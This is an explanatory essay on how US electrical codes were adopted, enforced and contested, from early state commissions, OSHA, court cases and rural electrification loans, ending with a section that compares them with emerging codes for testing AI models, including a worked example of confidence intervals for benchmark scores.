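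The National Fire Protection Association describes the code as enforced in all 50 states, which is true only if local adoption counts. Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri and Nevada mainly leave adoption to cities and counties. Alabama's adoption covers only state buildings, schools, hotels and cinemas. Adoption also does not guarantee enforcement. According to NEMA's *Adoption of the National Electrical Code by State or Local Jurisdiction*, an electrical manufacturers' table from around 2018, Alaska had three inspectors for all of the state outside Anchorage, Fairbanks and Juneau.

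Governments could adopt the 2023 edition of the National Electrical Code from 1 September 2022, according to Citel's *Where Is the National Electrical Code in Effect as of 2025*. Wisconsin adopted it on 1 September 2026, moving straight from the 2017 edition, according to Morris (2026), *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*. Pennsylvania brought in the 2020 edition on 1 January 2026, over three years after the 2023 edition became available. A contractor working near a state border may therefore have to follow two editions in the same week.

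Some of the delay is deliberate, because a longer interval gives builders stable rules and postpones the cost of new requirements. Connecticut, which still uses the 2020 edition, decided in 2026 to lengthen its building-code cycle, mainly for affordability, according to Building Design+Construction's *Connecticut joins possible trend of longer building code cycles* (2026).

### State commissions and the code for power lines

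Cities once adopted revisions more quickly. In 1918 the Bureau of Standards wrote that the NEC had become the general standard in municipalities, and that they had promptly adopted the revisions that fire insurers issued every two years. The Bureau wanted its own code, the NESC, to be as easy to update, so it asked state commissions to adopt it by administrative order and advised against statutes. A commission could accept a revision without waiting for the legislature.

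Utility commissions had authority over stations and lines, labour commissions mostly over workplaces, and city electricians mostly over buildings. One reason the Bureau divided the code into parts was to let each body adopt the part within its powers.

| Date | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 1917 | Montana legislature | Required future power lines crossing railways or signal lines to follow the code |
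| 30 April 1917 | Two Wisconsin commissions | Issued a joint order with a condensed version |
| 1 July 1917 | Pennsylvania's labour department | Put everything except the rules for lines into effect |
| 22 December 1917 | Indiana's utility commission | Required compliance with the rules for grounding low-voltage circuits |
| 4 February 1918 | Utah's utility commission | Adopted the code tentatively |

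Indiana's order gave legal force to grounding house circuits, roughly what Arthur Kennelly had failed to get into the NEC in 1896. Montana passed a statute, against the Bureau's advice.

The Bureau's list covers utility regulators in nineteen states and the District of Columbia, but only those in Wisconsin and Utah had adopted the whole code. Most of the others recommended it or used it as a reference. The Bureau was content with this for now because it had issued the code for trial. It warned companies that the rules might eventually become mandatory everywhere, and argued that following them would reduce compensation claims and insurance rates in the meantime.

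### The federal workplace rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the federal government a larger role. It required the Secretary of Labor to turn existing consensus standards, which private bodies had agreed on, into federal rules within two years of the Act taking effect. The new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could do this without the usual public notice and comment.

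According to OSHA's *Electrical Standard* (2007), the agency adopted the 1971 NEC by reference on 16 February 1972. The whole code applied to covered workplace installations made after 15 March of that year. Only about 16 of its provisions applied to older installations, which spared employers from rewiring thousands of factories.

OSHA's rules soon fell out of date because they named a specific edition of the NEC. By January 1981 the NFPA had issued three newer editions, but federal rules still required the 1971 text. OSHA's *Electrical Standards* (1981) explains that federal rulemaking was too slow to repeat every three years, and that much of the code had little to do with employees' safety. An NFPA committee set up in 1976 had selected the provisions that did protect employees, preferring rules that would not need frequent revision and that an inspector could check without shutting off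 the power or damaging the building. OSHA put these provisions into its own regulations and dropped the reference to the NEC.

That text lasted even longer. OSHA did not update it until 2007, so for 26 years its inspectors applied requirements matched to the 1978 NEC. OSHA argues that the 1981 text did not become obsolete, because the NFPA committee made only minor changes to its own version for fifteen years. That argument is reasonable for rules such as the requirement to cover live parts. OSHA could also tolerate an old text because others were enforcing the code. In 1981 it counted 37 states and more than 2,000 municipalities that based their electrical rules on the NEC, and more than 12,000 government inspectors.

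OSHA reports that workers' deaths from electric current fell by 9 per cent between 1992 and 2002, and lost-time injuries by 29 per cent between 1992 and 2001. It attributes most of this to its installation rules. But those rules did not change during the period, and OSHA offers no comparison with workplaces they did not cover. Some of the fall might be due to employers gradually replacing old wiring, or to the federal rules of the 1990s that reduced work on live circuits.

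### Two hundred jobs without a rule

In the summer of 1932 the Edison power companies of Baltimore, Boston, Cleveland, Detroit and St. Louis planned 200 installations of concentric wiring, in which a bare outer conductor surrounds an insulated inner one and carries the return current. Neither the NEC nor any of the city codes recognised the method, according to *The 1930s* (2001), a retrospective that the trade magazine EC&M based on its own back issues.

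By 1933 the work was going more slowly than the companies had expected, and they stopped new installations until the NEC had rules for it. One contract for 90 outlets came to only $75, about 83 cents each, so price was not the obstacle.

These companies could make the code binding on others because they controlled the connection to the supply, and their engineers could judge the method for themselves. Yet they waited for a committee. The magazine gives no reason, but the companies may have waited because city inspectors could have rejected the wiring or insurers could have objected to it. The Depression had also cut construction. The magazine's readers were contractors, who stood to lose money from such cheap wiring, so its editors may have been inclined to emphasise the code as a barrier.

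The code had much less influence on people with less to lose. In the mid-1930s the same magazine complained of "bootleg" wiring by unemployed electricians who worked without licences at very low prices. Its 1934 list of common violations includes pennies used in place of fuses. Unlicensed electricians doing small jobs for cash probably never met an inspector, while power companies needed the inspectors' cooperation on many future jobs.

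Portland, Oregon, partly addressed this in about 1932 with an ordinance requiring inspectors to re-examine every building within the city's fire limits at least every two years. Visits to 60 buildings led to 227 repair jobs worth $17,347.50, or nearly four jobs a building. The deputy inspector in charge welcomed the work for contractors. The repairs suggest how far wiring could depart from the code after its first inspection.

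### The code in a negligence case

A code can also affect a lawsuit over wiring that no inspector saw. Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. Normally the jury decides what reasonable care required. The code can serve as evidence on that question or, in some courts, settle it.

Suppose an electrician leaves the ground-fault interrupter out of the socket beside the kitchen sink, and a guest gets a severe shock. If the town has adopted the code, many states treat the violation as negligence in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se. The guest must show that the rule exists to protect people like them from this kind of harm, which is easy here. The jury then no longer has to decide whether a careful electrician might have left the device out.

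Other states treat the violation only as evidence, which the jury can weigh against the electrician's explanation. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence in itself, while breaking a city ordinance is only evidence of negligence. The legal effect of a missing device can therefore depend on which level of government adopted the rule.

Either way, the guest must prove that the violation caused the injury. If the guest touched both wires of the circuit at once and had no path to the ground, the current through the guest's body returned by the normal route. An interrupter trips only when some of the current fails to return, so having one would not have prevented the injury.

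In a town that never adopted the code, the guest's lawyer can often still introduce it through an expert witness, as evidence of what careful electricians do. OSHA applies similar reasoning to employers in a reply, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, about the NFPA's workplace electrical standard. An edition that OSHA has not adopted is not a federal rule, but it can help prove that a hazard was already recognised, which OSHA must show when it relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. An old edition may therefore be the legal minimum while a newer one can still be evidence against someone who ignored it.

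Following the code helps a defendant but usually does not guarantee a win, because a jury can decide that a careful person would have done more. In the best-known American case on this point, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), barges sank in a storm because the tugs towing them had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

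### A safety ruling written by a competitor's friends

Manufacturers have a reason to manipulate a code that determines which products people can use. The delegates who met in New York in 1896 saw this danger and let equipment makers speak but not vote. In the 1980s the Supreme Court decided two cases in which manufacturers had used a private code against a competitor.

The first case concerned boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which relies on volunteers from industry for much of its work, publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel before the water falls low enough for the boiler to overheat or explode. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In early 1971 an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to a competing device from Hydrolevel, which waited briefly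 before cutting off the fuel so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake.

The U.S. Supreme Court described McDonnell & Miller's response in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). John James, one of the company's vice-presidents, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the requirement, and worded it to get an unfavourable answer. ASME's staff referred the letter to Hardin, who wrote the answer. ASME sent it on its own stationery, signed by an employee.

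The reply warned that the water could fall to a dangerous level during the delay. But a device mounted high enough would still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. ASME sent Hydrolevel a clarification in 1972, but customers remained wary. Two years later ASME investigated and commended James for his conduct. His part in drafting the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit.

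The court held ASME liable by six votes to three, rejecting its argument that it should not have to pay for what volunteers had done for their own benefit. Customers had believed the reply because it carried ASME's name, and the society had given the subcommittee's officers the power to use that name. The majority also thought that if a society were liable only for misconduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to look for any. The NFPA, whose own codes depend on volunteers, filed a brief supporting ASME.

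### Two hundred and thirty new members

The other case concerned the NEC itself. In 1980, when almost all conduit was steel, a manufacturer proposed that the code accept plastic conduit. One of the code's expert panels approved the proposal, so it needed only a simple majority of the members present at the NFPA's annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, they recruited 230 people, including the wife of a sales director, and paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and when to vote, using walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, it would have passed without them by 390 to 164. The NFPA's board rejected an appeal because the companies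 had not broken its rules, although they had got around them.

The steel companies had scientific reason to fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in tall buildings, and the jury found that Allied had acted at least partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the code-writing process, and awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

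In its defence, Allied argued that influencing the NEC was a form of lobbying because governments routinely adopt the code by reference. American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby the government together, even for a law that harms a competitor. Allied's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that most states adopted the book "line by line".

In 1988 seven of the nine justices rejected this defence. They accepted that it had some force, because most of the harm came from governments adopting the code. But no government had given the NFPA any official authority, and people with a financial interest in the outcome held some of the votes. Allied therefore had no immunity for the damage the code did apart from its adoption by governments. The court also refused to accept Allied's compliance with the NFPA's rules as proof that its conduct was lawful, which put pressure on standards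 bodies to write better rules.

The $3.8 million covered only lost sales that did not depend on any government adopting the 1981 edition, so it is a rough measure of how strongly the code bound people without the force of law. Laboratories would not normally list a product that fell outside the code, many insurers refused to cover buildings that departed from it, and many contractors and inspectors would not use such a product. The steel companies also advertised the plastic's exclusion, which may have increased the figure. The 1984 edition allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys, so the packed meeting delayed a compromise by one edition.

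### Who owns a code that has become law

Adoption by reference also obliges people to obey a text that a private body sells. The NFPA, the standards organisation ASTM and a third society sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had put standards online after governments adopted them, including editions of the NEC. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled for the non-profit in 2023, holding that non-commercial publication of such standards is fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent (Reporters Committee, *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*). The Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, had filed a brief in the case.

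ASTM then sued UpCodes, a business that lets anyone with a free account read building codes and the standards they incorporate, and charges for extra tools. On 7 April 2026 the appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, refused to order UpCodes to remove ten ASTM standards while the case continues. All ten were part of a building code that Philadelphia and other places had adopted. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the judges thought that UpCodes was publishing the law, while ASTM wrote standards to promote good practice, and that a person cannot comply with a standard after reading only part of it. Both points counted in favour of fair use.

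The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, objects in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that a worthy purpose is not enough to justify copying. The objection has some merit, because UpCodes copied the text word for word and people who need to comply with a standard can use either version. But those people must obey that particular text, which is not true of most copyrighted works.

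The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, goes further and holds that standards lose their copyright once they become law, according to an article reposted by the copyright blogger Currier. That rule would protect anyone who copies them, whereas under fair use a court has to examine each copier's circumstances, including whether the copying reduces the publisher's income.

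The Third Circuit could not settle whether UpCodes would reduce ASTM's income by posting its standards. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards since the building code incorporated them, so most of the editions UpCodes displayed were still law but no longer the latest. They may therefore take few sales from the current editions. The NFPA already lets people read the NEC free online and also sells copies, and Minnesota's committee gave its members links to both. The judges acknowledged that the public would be worse off if lost sales stopped ASTM from updating its standards, but they had no figures for how much of its revenue came from standards that governments had adopted.

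## Rural electrification and rules attached to loans

In the 1930s an electrical code usually became law through a city ordinance, and city inspectors enforced it. Most farms had neither inspectors nor electricity. Only 10.9 per cent of farms had power from a central station in 1935, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, a history that the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) revised in 1981. The REA, a federal agency, lent money to bring electricity to farms and made safety rules a condition of its loans.

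### Farms without inspectors

The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 defined a rural area as anywhere outside a town of more than 1,500 people, so the Rural Electrification Administration worked in the places least likely to employ an electrical inspector. According to Brainfiller's summary, a September 1931 article in the electrical inspectors' magazine had already called for protecting rural people from the new hazards that came with a "Revolutionary Change" in farm life.

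Safety features also raised the price for people who had very little cash. Joining an electric cooperative cost $5, and one organiser in South Carolina sometimes had to accept $2 and a promise of the other $3. According to the agency's history, a Georgia farmer whose house stood too far from the line spent $50 to move the house because an extension would have cost $165.

Strict rules could therefore do harm if they made electricity too expensive. A family that could not afford it kept its kerosene lamps, which also started fires. A retired South Carolina teacher told the agency about a school where a child knocked over a lamp during an evening meeting, and many people died in the fire and the crush on the stairs.

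Some farmers had already built lines for themselves. In 1917 a group near Kalona, Iowa, put up six miles of line, digging the holes and raising the poles themselves. According to *Rural Electrification Before REA*, a house mover died a couple of years later while lifting a span of the wire, and the farmers paid $20 each in compensation. Loan conditions, unlike compensation, can be set before a line is built.

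### A loan with specifications attached

Morris Cooke, the engineer who first ran the REA, expected power companies to do 90 per cent of the work because he thought running a utility was too complicated for rural people, according to *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*. But few companies applied, and they proposed rates that Cooke considered far too high. His first four loans went to three cooperatives and a town. The Act of 1936 then gave public bodies and non-profit groups priority.

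In an electric cooperative the customers own the system, and each has one vote. Farmers who wanted a loan had to form a corporation, sign up members and show that they could repay it. The agency was likely to approve a line if it would serve three members a mile.

*Electricity for the Farm through REA*, a 1941 pamphlet from the Rural Electrification Administration, lists the conditions on the agency's loans. Contractors had to follow the agency's specifications and use standard materials. They also had to obey the National Electrical Safety Code (NESC) for power lines and any stricter state or local code. The agency had to approve the technical qualifications of the cooperative's manager.

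The pamphlet explains that these conditions protect the government's loan. Farmers did not have to mortgage their farms. The agency usually took a mortgage on the cooperative's poles, wires and other property, and the cooperative had up to 25 years to repay. If the line fell down in the tenth year, the cooperative would lose its income and the agency would lose much of its security. The agency thus had its own money at stake, as the fire insurers did, but it had less financial reason to worry about hazards that left the line standing, such as a bad socket in a kitchen.

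Loan conditions mattered more because cooperatives were avoiding other supervision. Private power companies answered to state utility commissions, some of which had adopted the NESC. *Getting a Legal Foothold* recounts how the agency's lawyers argued that a cooperative was not legally a public utility. Their model state law of 1937 exempted cooperatives from commission oversight on the ground that organisations owned by their customers regulate themselves.

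That argument works better for prices than for safety. Members notice a high bill and can vote out the directors, but they cannot easily tell whether a pole is strong enough. The chief engineer of Wisconsin's cooperatives wrote that the average member knew nothing about building lines, was aware of this, and left the details to the engineers, "embarrassingly so in some cases". In practice, the lender and the engineers regulated safety.

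### How the money enforced the rules

The month-to-month process is clearest in Wisconsin, whose cooperatives formed a joint engineering office in April 1936. The Wisconsin Rural Electric Cooperative Association's *First Yearbook* (1938) describes the procedure.

The office consulted the REA, the telephone companies and code enforcement bodies, then issued a 58-page book of instructions to its staff. It also prepared graphs and tables, similar to the first NEC's table for wires and fuses, so engineers could look up the right wire size, pole size, pole spacing and sag. One engineer lived on each project from start to finish and supervised the contractor.

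The contractor expected monthly payments. Before the agency advanced the money, the engineer had to certify how much line the contractor had built, and the cooperative's lawyer had to confirm that the cooperative had the right to build on the land. A share of each payment stayed unpaid until the engineers had taken a final inventory and the agency had approved the settlement. A contractor who used the wrong materials risked losing that share.

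The same office designed the lines, supervised the building and certified the work for a fee of about 4 per cent of the construction cost, so it had little to gain by finding fault with a finished job. But the agency held back part of that fee as well until it approved the final settlement.

Cooperatives also expected to borrow again. By the end of 1937, four of Wisconsin's first five projects had asked for bids on an extension. A cooperative that had broken its promises on the first loan would have found a second harder to get, and few other lenders wanted to lend to it.

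### Cheaper lines that still had to meet the code

The agency had to make lines cheap enough for farmers to afford while keeping them strong enough to meet the code. According to its history, rural lines had cost between $1,500 and $2,000 a mile before 1935. By the end of 1936, nine projects in nine states had cost an average of $941 a mile, and by 1939 the average was under $825.

The saving matters more because only a few customers share it on each mile of line. The table assumes three members a mile and a loan repaid in equal instalments over 25 years at 3 per cent, near the top of the range the agency charged.

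| Line cost per mile | Cost per member | Repayment per member per month |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (before 1935, high) | $667 | $3.19 |
| $1,500 (before 1935, low) | $500 | $2.39 |
| $941 (end of 1936) | $314 | $1.50 |
| $825 (1939) | $275 | $1.32 |

*Rural Electrification Changed Farm Life Forever in Wyoming* reports that members of one cooperative paid $3.50 a month for 40 kilowatt-hours, and that some switched off their power at the meter when they reached 40. At that price, a $2,000 line would have taken nine-tenths of the bill, leaving a tenth for electricity, linemen's pay and everything else, while an $825 line took less than two-fifths.

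The agency had an interest in making the earlier costs look high. Power companies put the cost at $1,356 a mile or more, according to Asterisk's *How Co-ops Electrified America*, and measured from $1,356 the saving by 1939 is about 39 per cent instead of 59. The figures for the new costs look sound. The Wisconsin yearbook lists what contractors received for completed projects. For eight of these, covering about 1,790 miles, they received between $851 and $945 a mile, with an average of about $904. Engineering fees would add a few per cent. The agency credits its engineers for the low costs, but low wages in the Depression probably helped too.

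Much of the saving came from using fewer poles. The new lines needed about 18 poles per mile instead of the typical 30, which widened the gap between poles from about 176 feet to 293. A wire between two poles sags by roughly *wL²/8T*, where *w* is its weight per foot, *L* the gap and *T* the tension. Lengthening the gap by two-thirds makes the same wire, pulled equally tight, sag 2.8 times as far, which could bring it dangerously close to the ground. So the engineers used stronger wire that could be pulled tighter. Wisconsin's lines were designed so that the wire would never carry more than 60 per cent of its breaking load, even under heavy ice and wind.

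The usual farm line also had only two wires, so builders could mount one above the other and leave out the wooden crossarm. Standard designs let contractors send specialised crews along the road in sequence. A boy on the back of a truck threw out a stake every 300 feet, measured with a rope. Other crews followed to dig the holes, deliver and fit out the poles, raise them and string the wire. A good crew finished three miles a day.

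Because the NESC is largely performance-based, engineers could space the poles differently as long as the line was strong enough. The more prescriptive NEC had delayed the power companies' cheaper indoor wiring in 1933.

### The Iowa ice storm

In the winter of 1938 the heaviest sleet storm in the local Weather Bureau's records struck eastern Iowa. By the agency's account, the storm brought down more than 5,000 telephone poles and broke telephone wires in more than 200,000 places. On the lines the agency had financed, the wires broke in only 200 places and one pole snapped. Another 17 miles of poles fell without breaking, and crews easily put them up again. The agency considered its lightweight design vindicated.

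The figures are impressive, but the comparison favors the new lines. The agency does not say how many miles of telephone line and power line were in the storm's path. Telephone poles often carried many wires, which collect more ice, and some were probably old, while none of the cooperatives' poles could have stood for more than about three years. Only one of the cooperatives' poles broke, but about 300 fell, since 17 miles of line came down at 18 poles a mile. A better test would have compared the cooperatives' lines with power companies' heavier ones in the same storm.

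Strong lines were still dangerous to people near them. John Costan, a former cooperative lineman, recalled in the Southern Oral History Program's *Rural Electrification* that residents sometimes died of electric shock while trying to help crews repair damaged lines. The NESC had rules for trained crews working on live lines, but a neighbour who stopped to help would not have known them.

### Companies that could refuse the loan

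The loan conditions bound only borrowers, and most private power companies did not borrow. *Electrifying Rural America* (Sablik, 2020) quotes the economic historian Carl Kitchens, who says the loan offers restricted what the companies could do and the two sides could not agree on the restrictions. A company that could raise money elsewhere, or could leave the farms without power, did not need to accept a lender's terms.

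How much this limited the reach of the rules depends on how many farms the companies served. The historian Richard Hirsh disputes the traditional account that the companies neglected farmers until the government stepped in. In *Powering American Farms* (2022), he argues that private companies did much of the groundwork in the 1920s, along with agricultural engineers at universities who showed farmers how to use electricity profitably. On his website, Hirsh reports that the companies quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933.

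Both accounts can be true. If about one farm in ten had power by the early 1930s, a fourfold rise means that only two or three in a hundred had it in 1923. The companies had expanded farm service quickly from almost nothing, but nine farms in ten still had no power. By February 1941, after less than six years of federal lending, nearly one farm in three had it.

Casey Cater, in a review of the book for the *Indiana Magazine of History*, finds Hirsh convincing on his main point, that the companies did not wholly ignore farms. But Cater thinks Hirsh often takes the industry's promoters at their word and relies on studies the companies commissioned. Cater also notes, from Hirsh's own evidence, that companies spent paltry sums on farms before 1935 and became interested largely because they feared publicly owned power. Sablik cites the economist John Neufeld's explanation that large holding companies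 controlled many utilities by the 1930s, and with few rivals they had little reason to hurry into the countryside.

According to the publisher's description of Hirsh's book, private firms connected more farms than the REA did until 1950. If so, the agency's loan terms governed a minority of new farm connections for about fifteen years. Private lines followed the NESC only where a state commission required it or the company chose to. The agency influenced some of these lines indirectly, because companies built more rural lines once cooperatives began competing with them. Some were "spite lines", which a company put up almost overnight to take the best part of a cooperative's territory, and the haste may have made them less safe.

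### Wiring the farmhouse

The agency's specifications covered lines only as far as the customer's house. Members had to pay for their own house wiring, which cost an average of $70. The agency promoted a group wiring plan that cut the average to about $55, presumably because one contractor could wire many neighbouring houses under one agreement.

The agency also lent money for wiring. A cooperative borrowed from it and could relend a member up to 80 per cent of the cost, usually at 6 per cent interest. For a $55 job, a farmer could pay $11 in cash and then about 85 cents a month for five years.

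The agency could not have used these loans to enforce its standards in most homes, because they paid for too little of the wiring. By February 1941 it had allotted $358 million, of which only about $7.3 million, or 2 per cent, was for wiring and plumbing together. Its borrowers then served 691,000 customers. Wiring them at $55 each would have cost about $38 million, so the loans could not have covered even a fifth of that.

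The National Electrical Code (NEC) was the obvious code for a farmhouse, but it was law only where the state or county had adopted it. The 1941 pamphlet calls safe and adequate wiring absolutely necessary, but its account of wiring loans mentions no code or inspector. It does cite the National Electrical Safety Code (NESC) for power lines.

The Rural Electrification Administration did publish advice on wiring. It reprinted a six-page leaflet, *Electric wiring. REA, helping you to help yourself*, in 1937 and issued a four-page one with a checklist, *Electric wiring. Plan common-sense wiring system*, in 1938. A checklist could help a farmer deal with a contractor, but the farmer still could not see the wiring inside the walls.

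Many customers knew almost nothing about electricity. A Kentucky farmer remembered his father turning on the first bulb and holding on to the pull-chain because he thought the light would go out if he let go. In 1938 the superintendent of a Michigan project wrote of hundreds of homes fully wired and waiting for the current. Any inspector would have had to check them all before the line went live.

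The supplier was the most likely inspector, since it could refuse to connect a house. Before a power company connected Dudley Bagley's farm in North Carolina, the company's expert inspected and praised the wiring, which Bagley had installed himself. Bagley ran the state's rural electrification programme, so his wiring was probably better than most. In Wyoming, a lineman named Fred Schott got his city's first licence to wire homes and also worked for the local electric system. Where the only licensed electrician worked for the supplier, nobody independent was qualified to check his work. Two cases are too few to show what usually happened.

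The record of how the electricians' union, the IBEW, responded to cheap farm wiring is thin, and it is unclear whether the union objected. The programme offered the union's members work, and Cooke had insisted that the agency be free to hire skilled labour instead of serving mainly as a jobs scheme for the unskilled. *Rural Electrification in the United States*, a bibliography (Davis, 1954), lists a September 1935 article on organised labour's interest in the agency's success, published in the *American Federationist*, the magazine of the American Federation of Labor. The article suggests general support from the labour movement, but it appeared four months after the agency was founded, before group wiring had shown how a low price might affect electricians' pay. Some cooperatives also let members do unskilled work on the lines and put their wages towards their wiring, which the union might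 have disliked.

### The rule that survives

The REA is now the Rural Utilities Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, and its loans still carry the old condition in a stronger form. Under 7 CFR 1724.50, a borrower must design, build, operate and maintain its whole electric system to the current National Electrical Safety Code and any state or local safety requirements, "regardless of the source of financing". A cooperative that borrows federal money for one substation must also meet the code on a line it paid for with its own savings.

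The rule refers to the "most current and accepted" criteria of the NESC, so borrowers do not have to wait for the government to adopt each new edition. A loan condition like this is probably easier to defend in court than a town ordinance that automatically adopts new editions of the NEC, because the borrower agrees to the condition in return for money.

The rule also sets a minimum strength for overhead lines, using the NESC's grades for the strength of a line's supports. Local lines that serve customers must meet at least Grade C, and transmission lines, which carry power in bulk, must meet the stronger Grade B.

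Materials have to pass a separate check. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electric Standards and Specifications for Materials and Construction* bases its requirements on contracts between the agency and its borrowers. Where the agency has set criteria for a type of equipment, borrowers must generally buy an item that it has accepted. A manufacturer applies with drawings, test data and usually a sample. One committee must agree unanimously; otherwise, a second committee decides by majority vote. As with Underwriters Laboratories' label, the manufacturer may not change the design in ways that affect the product's quality or strength without asking first.

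The committees' scope excludes "consumer-owned electric wiring facilities". A cooperative can therefore meet every federal condition on its poles, wires and transformers while supplying a farmhouse whose wiring no public inspector has checked.

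## Codes for testing AI models

Electrical codes worked partly because they gave inspectors and lenders something definite to check, such as the thickness of a wire or the strength of a pole. A code for testing AI models has to make evaluations checkable in the same way. In 2025 and 2026, government institutes, AI companies, academics and independent testers published rules or guidance for evaluations. Some of it is good, but none of it lets an outsider check a test as quickly as an inspector could check a fuse against the code's table.

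### What a testing code has to settle

Suppose a company gives a new model 100 hacking exercises and the model solves 62. Whether that result is worrying depends on choices the company made in testing the model.

The exercises have to measure the ability the company is worried about. Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver hunts for a hidden piece of text, and skill at these may not carry over to attacking a real network. The same model may also solve far fewer exercises with a vague prompt and no tools than with a careful prompt, a program for running code and more time to reason. Testers call the work of bringing out what a model can do "elicitation". If the exercises are on the internet, the model's training data may have included the answers. The answers also have to be marked, and another AI model often does this for written work.

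A code also needs rules on how many tasks and repeat runs are enough, how to state the uncertainty in a score, which records the tester must keep, and what outsiders may see. If someone other than the developer runs the test, the code also needs rules on access and payment.

### Who has written one

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In February 2026 they published a list of practices they agreed on. They completed a fuller version, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at their July meeting in Seoul.

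The network wrote it for third-party evaluators, especially new ones. It covers computer-graded tests that others have already built, most of which measure what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break through a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

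The document builds on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency that, as the National Bureau of Standards, began the National Electrical Safety Code. NIST was inviting comments on the draft when it announced the network's February list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network drew on the draft for three principles of test design: results should be comparable between models, test conditions should resemble real use, and testers should weigh thoroughness against cost.

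AI companies have written their own guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, based *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms. Its later *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes what members do or have considered. The Forum did not offer it as a standard because, it wrote, no such standards yet existed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) presents the company's lessons from outside testing.

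Academics have produced the most detailed procedures. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) adapts practices from software testing, data mining and psychology into a step-by-step protocol. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on 52 papers that proposed ways of evaluating AI, selected from an initial 748. Two reviewers extracted 730 separate recommendations from them. The team then interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff, though the paper's abstract gives the number as 10.

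In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1, a text for third-party evaluators. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 proposes minimum conditions for independent work and covers access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

| Code | What it mainly governs | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Network's document (July 2026) | Planning, running and recording automated tests | Guidance for new evaluators; no named adopters |
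| NIST's AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmark tests | A main basis of the network's document |
| Frontier Model Forum's report (August 2025) | When and how developers use outside assessors | Describes members' existing practice |
| OpenAI's playbook (May 2026) | How outsiders should test advanced models | OpenAI's testing with US and UK government institutes |
| PREP-Eval | Planning a test and registering the plan | Six example evaluations by its own designers |
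| Evaluation Cards (June 2026) | What a published result should include | Its designers' audit of 5,816 models |
| AEF-1 (2025) | Access, pay and conflicts of interest | Researchers cite it as a minimum |

The verb in the network's document is nearly always "should", the word the Bureau of Standards chose in 1915 for rules it was not ready to require.

### One rule and 100 tasks

The network asks evaluators to report results with a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval. This is one of the plainest rules in these texts, and a good one for testing compliance because following it takes only arithmetic.

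Suppose the company testing the model that solved 62 of 100 hacking exercises has promised extra safeguards for any model able to solve 70 per cent of such exercises. Both figures are invented. The 100 exercises are a sample of those the company could have set, so a different sample could have given a higher or lower score. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share solved and *n* the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent.

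To follow the rule, a company cannot report only "62 per cent" but must write something like "62 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 52 to 72, from 100 tasks run once each". Readers can then see that the test does not rule out a true figure above 70.

The network also recommends running each task several times, because a model may solve an exercise on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose this model always solves 40 of the exercises, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 40 on 55 per cent of attempts. On average it still scores 62. The table compares three tests, assuming the same mix of exercises in each.

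| Test | Total runs | 95% interval around a score of 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 exercises, once each | 100 | 52.5–71.5% |
| 100 exercises, five times each | 500 | 54.2–69.8% |
| 500 different exercises, once each | 500 | 57.7–66.3% |

Running a model repeatedly on the same exercises reduces the effect of luck on each result, but it cannot show how the model would do on exercises outside the test. For the same computing bill, adding exercises is much better than repeating old ones. However, good exercises are expensive to write, while rerunning old ones takes only computer time.

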